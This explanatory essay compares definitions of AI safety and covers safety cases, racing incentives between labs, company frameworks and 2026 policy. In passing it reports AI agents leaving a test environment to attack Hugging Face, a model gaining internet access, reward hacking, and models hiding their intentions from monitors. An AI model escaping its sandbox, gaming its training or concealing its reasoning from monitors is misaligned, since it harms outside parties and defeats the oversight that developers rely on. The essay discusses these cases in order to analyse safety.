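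Companies' actions are better evidence. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that the major AI companies were cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems, while reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research. Many companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the model capabilities that would trigger extra precautions. According to Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. The two exceptions they found were NVIDIA's framework, which covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

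### Counting the papers

Three teams have examined published research to find which concept of the field researchers use in practice. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a check with a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Among people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, safety or ethics. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the camps.

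These figures overstate the split, because 51 per cent of the authors in that network had a record that matched keywords from both lists. Separate circles of co-authors are also only indirect evidence about a concept, since heart surgeons and psychiatrists seldom publish together but would both say they practise medicine.

Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

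But the model had to put each paper in exactly one category, and Silva and Oduro had told it that discrimination belonged to ethics and that misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk belonged to safety. A paper on biased hiring could therefore hardly count as safety. They openly call their definitions a design choice. They measured how seldom work that fits the narrow official definition discusses effects on society. Their figures cannot show that most researchers use that definition.

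Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came to nearly the opposite view in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They worried that the association with existential risk drives away people who do safety work for other reasons, and they wanted to see what the peer-reviewed research was about. On 1 November 2023 they searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

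The search produced 2,666 papers. Another 117 came from following citations outwards from 11 influential works. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full and kept 383. They dropped any paper that was not mainly about AI, that did not give the need for safe AI as a motive, or that applied only to one narrow domain.

They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. These are, from the most common to the least:

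1. noise and outliers in the data
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody understands
3. misspecified systems, where designers have misunderstood the requirements
4. lack of control enforcement, which includes misaligned goals
5. unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change after training
8. undesirable behaviour, such as resisting correction

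The papers that deal directly with existential risk are in the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also mapped which terms often occur together and found four clusters. The largest concerned people and society, with terms such as trust and accountability. The others concerned reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) and adversarial attacks. They conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology, and they ask for a definition that covers all of it.

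Their sample is biased towards that conclusion. As they acknowledge, it omits most preprints (papers posted online before peer review), along with forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where people worried about catastrophe do much of their writing. The search word "robust" also brings in a lot of statistical work on messy data, which may be why noise came top. The review is good evidence that safety motivates a lot of ordinary engineering research, but it doesn't show how large a share of the field that research makes up.

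A paper on a classifier that handles mislabelled photographs well could count as AI safety for Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, but Silva and Oduro would put it in a separate category, "reliability". Researchers have to choose a definition before they can count anything, so counting can't settle which definition is right. The company frameworks are the most convincing evidence about the operative concept, and they suggest that frontier developers act on something close to the Catastrophic Conception. It is much less clear that researchers in general do.

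### The argument for the broad definition

Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept it would be best to have, whatever people mean at present. Philosophers call this conceptual engineering. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety explains what unites the field's central research, and it helps to reduce harm from AI.
2. The Safety Conception explains that unity better than its rivals do.
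3. The Safety Conception also does more than its rivals to reduce harm.
4. Researchers and policymakers should therefore act on the Safety Conception.

Some AI safety researchers write software that detects unusual inputs, and others write philosophy about whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power. The argument for treating their work as one field is that they all aim to prevent harm from AI.

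The Catastrophic Conception explains this less well, because most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to disaster. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because they were in its training text. A definition of the field that includes only the bomb instructions hides this common cause. The Engineering Conception excludes the philosophers, since a hazard analysis cannot show whether agents in general would want power.

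A defender of the Catastrophic Conception could reply that experiments on today's models count because they teach us about future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that this also assumes the lessons will carry over to quite different systems. Two teams could run much the same experiment, and only the team that already believed in future catastrophe would think to present it as AI safety.

The Safety Conception has a milder form of this problem, because it also depends on researchers' aims. If two teams study the same part of a model, one to prevent harm and the other out of curiosity, only the first is doing AI safety by this definition. The problem matters less in practice, though, because a researcher can aim to prevent harm without accepting any contested forecast.

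Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for harm reduction by comparing three imaginary research communities. In the Safe Scenario, people rank projects only by how much harm they expect each to prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. In the Catastrophic Scenario, only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the Engineering Scenario, every kind of harm counts, but the projects must use engineering methods and the experts must be engineers. They argue that the Safe Scenario will prevent the most harm because the other two communities exclude some useful projects before comparing them.

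### Would a broad field choose well?

The comparison assumes most of what it needs to prove. A community that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent will, almost by definition, do better than one that ranks them by something else. But adopting a broad concept does not ensure that funders and ministries will rank projects this way, because they also have budgets to defend and want results they can show.

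Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would correct a hospital's scheduling software and prevent five deaths next year, and the hospital's records would confirm it. The second would lower the yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people from 30 in a million to 20 in a million. The expected saving is:

0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year

In the Safe Scenario, the funder chooses to work on the disaster. A real committee with a broad remit might well choose the hospital every year, because nobody would see the deaths that the disaster project prevented.

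If the estimate for the disaster project were instead a hundred times too high, the project would actually prevent 0.1 deaths a year, and the hospital project would be fifty times better. A committee that may fund only work on catastrophes would still choose the disaster project. Which committee does more good depends on how people tend to err when they judge rare disasters, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer no evidence on that. They do observe, as a point against the Catastrophic Conception, that technical work is much easier to carry out and assess on existing systems. But this also suggests that a broad field would drift towards present harms whether or not those harms deserved priority.

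They anticipate the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out. They reply that in the Safe Scenario, work on catastrophe loses only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than other work. If it doesn't, as they suspect, then a field devoted to catastrophe was the less safe option. This is a good answer to someone who wants catastrophe to come first regardless of merit, but it doesn't help someone who accepts the goal of preventing the most harm and doubts that committees will recognise which work does so.

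That doubt does not count against the Safety Conception as a definition. A funder can treat bias and loss of control as parts of one field and still reserve a fixed share of its money for disasters that have never happened, much as a health service can protect a budget for pandemics. The doubt matters more for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical advice. They want shared conferences and journals, which would cost little to try. They also think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A merged team has one manager and one budget, so a mistaken ranking would do more damage there.

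### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli examine how the meaning of "safety" has changed, without judging whether the change is progress overall. They take the idea of "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and directed at someone with less power. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder acts, including those that were unintended or happened only once.

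Fearnley and Habli argue that safety in AI has expanded beyond the short list of harms that safety engineers traditionally used. It now extends to human extinction, emotional wellbeing and systemic injustice, such as biased lending or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. Some researchers want safety tests for chatbots to cover offensive language and effects on users' mental health. Engineers also seem to be widening their list. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which is about safety cases for frontier AI, includes "increasingly some psychological harm" among the harms that safety assurance deals with.

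They say the main cause is the technology. An older control system could not hold a conversation that deepened somebody's depression, so its designers had no reason to plan for one. Chatbots also draw attention to harms that they can cause unevenly, mild for most users but serious for a vulnerable few.

Extinction is an odd example of a new kind of harm, because death was on the engineers' list from the beginning. Fearnley and Habli point out that people who worry about existential risk also worry about the loss of human agency, which was never on the list. But which harms count as new also depends on whose usage we start from. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was the informal term of a small group concerned with catastrophe. If we start from that group's usage, extinction is the original meaning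 and bias was added later.

Fearnley and Habli find benefits in the wider concept. It encourages risk assessors to look beyond the model and its data to the users and institutions around it, and to notice how different harms combine. It also encourages developers who write safety cases to say which harms they have considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This last benefit may not need a wider concept, since a developer can list emotional dependence as a harm without anyone agreeing that it is a safety issue.

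One drawback they cite is the growth of hostile factions within the field, some of which resent the inclusion of social justice and others the inclusion of extinction risk. They also warn that a very broad concept can hide trade-offs. If safety includes fairness, it is harder to describe a case in which making a system fairer makes it more dangerous.

### Too much for one word

John Tasioulas, then director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said after the Bletchley summit that the declaration had stretched "safety" to include "[p]retty much all values under the sun" (University of Oxford, *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, 2023). He also called the result a "highly unstructured list of concerns" (Science in Parliament, *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment’ or largely symbolic*, 2024).

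In the Oxford comments, Tasioulas hoped that the stretching amounted to an admission that the existential-risk framing had been "unduly restrictive", so he was not defending the Catastrophic Conception. His colleague Brent Mittelstadt made the opposite complaint, that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism. Both had a point, because the summit paired a broad declaration with a narrow agenda.

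Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, makes the same complaint by comparing AI safety to the work of a government agency. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration protects people from physical harm at work. He asks readers to imagine that it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He argues that no single agency or profession could manage all that, so one term should not cover all of these concerns in AI.

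Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for many years, told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems that need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, preferred to drop the umbrella term in most cases and said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

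Albergotti's comparison is about an agency, while the Safety Conception is about a field, which can cover very different problems without one office handling them all. Medicine, for example, covers both acne and plague. The objection does count against a single institute or company team that has to deal with every harm from AI.

He also argued that grouping bias with bioweapons would expose both to political attack, and one person at a White House advisory meeting feared that "AI safety" would come to mean "woke AI". Kyle's decision to drop bias and Lutnick's complaint about "censorship" give this some support. But Lutnick also left out loss of control, which has little to do with culture wars, so a narrower term might not have protected it.

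Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti the opposite. She said the term had always been broad, because academic researchers and the trust and safety teams at technology companies had defined it that way, and the British were the ones trying to narrow it. She cited a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave at the time of the summit. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) quotes Harris as saying that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole.

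Nelson is right that people were working on these harms long before 2023, but it is less clear that they called their work "AI safety". Amodei and colleagues expressly left fairness and privacy to others in 2016, and Albergotti reports that until recently researchers on bias and surveillance considered themselves part of entirely separate fields. Even if the term had long covered these harms, it could still be overloaded, because it could have been too broad from the start.

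The vagueness may be useful, though. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something different communities can gather around without agreeing on exactly what it is. Tasioulas similarly thought officials might have wanted a neutral word for the Bletchley Declaration that rival factions could accept.

Wang also shows why this looseness is a problem. The 2022 Blueprint treated discrimination as a safety matter, while SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could comply with either one and still cause the harm that the other was meant to prevent.

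### Four cases

The table applies the traditional engineering definition and the three conceptions to four cases. Each cell shows whether work to prevent the harm would count as AI safety.

| Case | Traditional engineering definition | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring model ranks women lower than equally qualified men | No, or only as a secondary concern, because nobody suffers injury or damage to property | Yes, because it sets back the women's interests | No, because the harm is present and not catastrophic | Yes for testing and hazard analysis; no for a history of discrimination at work |
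| A lonely user grows dependent on a chatbot | Only if severe psychological injury is likely, though engineers are starting to include milder harm | Yes, if the dependence is a harm | No | Yes for a study of how the design encourages dependence; no for a philosophical essay on friendship |
| An agent leaves its test environment and enters a company's computers | Yes, if it could damage equipment or data or endanger people | Yes | Yes, if the work also bears on more capable systems that might escape control | Yes for stronger isolation and monitoring; no for a general theory of why agents seek power |
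| People gradually lose influence over their institutions as AI makes more of the decisions | No, because there is no injury and often no single faulty system | Yes, if the loss is a harm and AI causes it | Yes, if the loss could be drastic and permanent | Doubtful, because a hazard analysis normally starts from a particular system |

The hiring case shows most plainly how the choice of definition affects whom a government consults on safety. A government that appointed its safety advisers under the Catastrophic Conception would have no reason to include anyone who studies discrimination. Under the Engineering Conception, it would include the statistician who measured the gap between men and women, but not the employment lawyer who knows why the gap persists.

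The chatbot case depends on what counts as harm. A user who talks to a chatbot every evening may have a habit she enjoys, but if she stops seeing her friends and grows more depressed, her interests have clearly suffered. None of the three conceptions includes a threshold for when such a habit becomes harmful. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude her case either way, because definitions of catastrophic harm set a much higher threshold. One that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites requires "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Ten million users becoming mildly lonelier would not meet that definition, even if their combined loss were large.

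The agent is the only case that all four columns can include. Such a case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the definitions favour different work afterwards. An engineer would start by repairing the barrier around the test environment. A researcher worried about catastrophe would want to know why the agents crossed it, and whether a more capable system would cross it unnoticed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents, which is a reason not to rely on its methods alone.

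Under the Safety Conception, the answer is yes or a conditional yes in all four rows. This breadth avoids shutting out anyone's concerns, but it doesn't help a minister who can fund work on only one of the four problems decide which to choose.

People's loss of influence over institutions is the hardest case. It can happen without any accident or crime, through thousands of separate, reasonable decisions to let software handle benefit claims, news and hiring. An engineer would struggle to say which system to analyse. A supporter of the Catastrophic Conception can include the case, but only by forecasting that the loss will be drastic and permanent. A supporter of the Safety Conception has to say who is worse off. If people grew richer and more content as their influence shrank, some would deny that anyone had been harmed, while others would reply that people have an interest in governing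 themselves whether or not they miss it.

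## Why the work is both technical and political

A minister can define AI safety, but making systems safer also takes technical work. Researchers can find out what a model can do and make it less likely to cause harm, but they cannot determine by experiment how much of the remaining risk other people should accept. That is a political question, and competition makes it harder to settle because a company that decides carefully may fall behind one that does not.

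### What technical work supplies

Developers usually start with capability tests, which measure how often a model succeeds at tasks related to a hazard, such as finding flaws in software. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a user with better tools or instructions might get better results from it.

Alignment training changes what the model tends to do. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which can lead to reward hacking. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI advises developers to clean up their training data and penalise models that exploit the test environment. Safeguards, such as a sealed computing environment or software that blocks dangerous requests, limit the damage when training fails. Monitoring lets people or other software notice a harmful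 action and stop it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company combines these methods so that if one fails, another may still work. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Alignment matters more once employees or customers use the model. But the methods are not fully independent. Monitors catch a model more easily if it writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning. A model that learned to hide its intentions would therefore weaken both the monitoring and the evidence that it is aligned.

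Even a purely technical setting can contain a choice about whose interests matter. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. On a sensitive setting, the monitor catches 99 of the harmful actions and wrongly stops about 10,000 harmless ones. On a relaxed setting it catches 90 and wrongly stops about 1,000. The price of the sensitive setting is:

9,000 extra interruptions ÷ 9 extra harmful actions stopped = 1,000 interruptions for each

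Engineers can measure how many interruptions a stricter monitor setting causes, and perhaps build a monitor that causes fewer, but they cannot measure whether preventing the harmful actions justifies those interruptions. Few people would accept them to prevent rude emails, but almost everyone would to prevent break-ins at a hospital. The company using the monitor bears the interruptions while the hospital suffers the break-ins, so the company has a reason to prefer the relaxed setting.

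### A safety case for an imaginary system

A safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in its context, can make such choices explicit. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers became interested in them.

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI assistant to check prescriptions for dangerous doses. Its pharmacists handle a million prescriptions a year, and 10,000 of these contain a serious error. Without the assistant, the pharmacists miss 300 of the errors. A trial suggests that with it they would miss 100.

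However, the assistant makes errors more likely to be missed in patients with undiagnosed kidney disease, who need lower doses of many drugs. It relies on their records, which do not mention the disease, and pharmacists who trust it look less closely at the patient. Missed errors in this group rise from 15 to 25 a year, while among all other patients they fall from 285 to 75. The hospitals cannot exclude the group because nobody knows who is in it until later.

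| Step | The hospitals' claim | Evidence | Does it rest on a value judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | The assistant checks doses on adult wards, and a pharmacist always makes the decision | Design documents and ward rules | No, if the description is accurate |
| 2. Hazards | The assistant may miss an overdose, delay a needed drug or make pharmacists less attentive | Past incidents and interviews with staff | Yes. The list omits patients' privacy and pharmacists' loss of skill |
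| 3. Risk | Missed errors fall from 300 to 100 a year | The trial | Partly. The count is factual, but someone must decide how large a trial is large enough |
| 4. Comparison | The assistant is safer than present practice | The trial | Yes. The hospitals could have compared it with hiring more pharmacists |
| 5. Distribution | The overall gain justifies ten more missed errors among patients with undiagnosed kidney disease | Trial results for each group | Yes |
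| 6. Monitoring | The hospitals will switch the assistant off if staff find more than 15 missed errors in a month | Monthly audits | Yes. Another hospital might choose 10 |
| 7. Conclusion | The remaining risk is acceptable | Steps 1 to 6 | Yes |

A kidney patients' charity could accept every number in the trial and still reject step 5. The hospitals might answer that an unnoticed error becomes less likely for almost any patient. The charity could point out that a routine blood test would find many of the undiagnosed patients. Technical work can sometimes narrow a disagreement about values like this, though someone still has to decide whether the test is worth its cost.

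The hospitals' engineers could fill in the whole table themselves. But if Habli is right that the people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether it is acceptable, patients or a regulator acting for them have a better claim than the engineers to decide steps 5 and 7. A safety case does not give them that power, but it lets them see which step to dispute, unlike a bare assurance that the assistant is "safe".

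### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like this documentation to amount to a safety case, but called that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of AI capability brings its own complexity.

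Under the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and do not apply when a company deploys a model, internally or externally.

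A training run is harder to argue about than the dose checker. The model has no stated use yet, and its abilities change during the run, so evidence from the first week may be out of date by the fourth. It helps that the company controls the model's surroundings, but outsiders may still be exposed, as Hugging Face was in July.

Giving several people a veto is a stronger check than asking one person for approval, but all the reviewers named work for the company that wants the model. According to OpenAI's later account of its procedures, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee such decisions. The committee is further removed from the research managers, but the people exposed to the risk still don't make the decision. The proposal would therefore mostly improve the steps on hazards, evidence and monitoring, while leaving the company to judge whether the remaining risk was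 acceptable.

OpenAI's leaders later accepted that they should not make some decisions alone. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they think laboratories should not set these limits on their own. Altman and Brockman also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold.

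OpenAI suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. But even a perfect measure would only show how capable a model was. Society would still have to choose the limit, and OpenAI left open how to enforce it.

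### Why one careful company may not be enough

Suppose two companies, A and B, are building similar models. Each can be fast or careful, where being careful means testing thoroughly and waiting for repairs. The table shows imaginary payoffs, with company A's first. Each company's payoff represents everything that company itself cares about.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
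| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both choose to be fast and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies.

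A promise to be careful does not help, because each company still gains a point by breaking it. If a regulator fines fast companies 2 points, a fast company gets 2 points when its rival is careful and −1 when its rival is also fast. A careful company still gets 3 and 0 in those cases. Both companies therefore choose to be careful, and neither pays the fine.

Suppose a company is sure to gain 1 by breaking a rule. If the regulator catches every violation, any fine above 1 is enough to deter it. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the fine has to exceed 4, because the company pays it only a quarter of the time. The penalty and the chance of detection therefore matter more than the wording of the rule. A company may sincerely ask for a rule that binds it, because the rule binds its rival too.

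### Where real companies differ

Real companies meet repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible without a regulator. Suppose each company stays careful as long as the other does, and otherwise switches to speed for good. A company that breaks ranks gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If *p* is the probability that the race continues to another round, care brings at least as much in total when:

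3 / (1 − *p*) ≥ 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/3

A one-in-three chance of another round is a low requirement. But the calculation assumes each company can see what the other did, and training runs are mostly private. It also assumes no single round decides the race. A company that expects AI to begin building its own successors might doubt this, because it could think whoever is ahead at that moment will stay ahead.

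Care can also bring rewards that the table omits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when new employees chose the company for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then usually take an interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If a good reputation added more than a point to the payoff from care, both companies would choose care without any rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build the most capable systems, which pushes its rivals to speed up. Both effects can be real, since a rival may copy Anthropic's tests while trying to overtake it.

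Companies also suffer some of the harm from their own accidents, so they have a selfish reason to take some care. That reason is weakest when the harm falls on strangers, and the table doesn't include payoffs for strangers. Two companies could be careful by their own standards and still impose a risk that the public would refuse. The public might also want faster work on a medicine than either company would choose. Even with a rule that ends the race, someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

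### Company safety policies

The companies first tried to manage these risks through voluntary frontier safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first framework to September 2023 and describes the frameworks' aim as keeping risk at "an acceptable level", though in practice each company chooses that level.

That first framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective that February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. It recommends that developers at certain levels of capability give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will work towards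 its recommendations for the industry but does not commit to them unconditionally. The old policy presented some of them as Anthropic's own commitments.

That February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A related clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

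One would expect such clauses from the payoff table. Their defenders can argue that a careful company that stops alone gets 0 and leaves the most advanced models to someone less careful. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down on their own, which is harder to explain with the simple model. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and fixed flaws its own agents had found. OpenAI also held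 back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and was prepared to wait longer. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued, which made up for part of the lost time.

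These decisions are evidence against the strict version of the model, in which nobody ever slows down alone. They are weaker evidence that voluntary restraint will be enough. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure of its own, and both companies decided for themselves when they had done enough. OpenAI also cited the competitive disadvantage of slowing down as a reason for common standards, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). A longer pause, or one with no recent incident to justify it, would be a harder test of voluntary restraint.

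### The letter and Amodei's essays

Employees of leading AI companies had already asked the American government for help. On 28 July, 1,134 of them, including Amodei, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later, 1,224 people had signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, as thezvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

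Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing AI development if it ever became necessary. They did not call for an immediate pause. One technical tool would be a way for one country to check another's training runs. Governments would also need to agree on who could order a slowdown and on what evidence.

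Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as a call for a slowdown. That month, ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* reported that he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only part Anthropic committed to on its own. That fits the payoff table, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, but slowing down alone could put it at a serious disadvantage.

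In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern them. He thought a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted legislation to include:

- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, and public reports of serious incidents
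- mandatory tests and audits by the government or approved third parties, with authority to block a model that poses a risk society cannot accept
- independent evaluators with access close to that of an employee
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, which the regulator could extend
- safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and authority to stop training or deployment when a company fails to meet them

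Together these would add a rule with inspectors and a penalty, which the two-company model lacks. They would also let a public authority decide whether a risk is acceptable. Thezvi doubts that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and thinks Amodei asserts that they can without arguing for it. If thezvi is right, the rules might make every company equally careful and still leave too much risk.

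OpenAI's public position is less clear. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, had asked Congress on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements. But NDTV Profit reported in *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* that, according to the company, its proposed international standards would not automatically lead to requirements for licences or approval before release. Governments could use such standards to compare risks, but would need separate legal powers to block a release.

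### The White House Accord and its supporters

President Trump preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes. The companies agreed to have controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check these controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits.

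The Accord has no formal means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In the two-company model, the fine for breaking an unenforced agreement is zero, so companies still gain by moving faster. Such an agreement could still work if customers or investors found out that a company had broken its word and punished it.

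The auditors could help with that. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire them by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore be hired before the standards they are to check are in place. The companies stressed the need to develop standards for these audits and plan to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026).

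Basu (2026) summarised Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The vice-president likewise praised working with companies rather than regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). Like the other pauses, this one shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay, but not that every company will do so when the delay is expensive.

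There is also good reason to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competition. A large company can afford auditors that a new one can't. This is a reason to match the rules to a model's capabilities and to look closely at who wrote them. But a rule can benefit a company and still prevent harm, so it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

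Trump and Amodei could agree on the result of every capability test and still disagree about regulation. They would have to weigh the benefits of faster development against the risk, and choose whether to trust companies or officials with the decision.

### Two meanings of safetywashing

In one of its two meanings, "safetywashing" is presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Richard Ren and colleagues used the word this way in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of ability into a single capabilities score for each model, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures most of the difference between models. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on this score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order,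 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are in reverse order.

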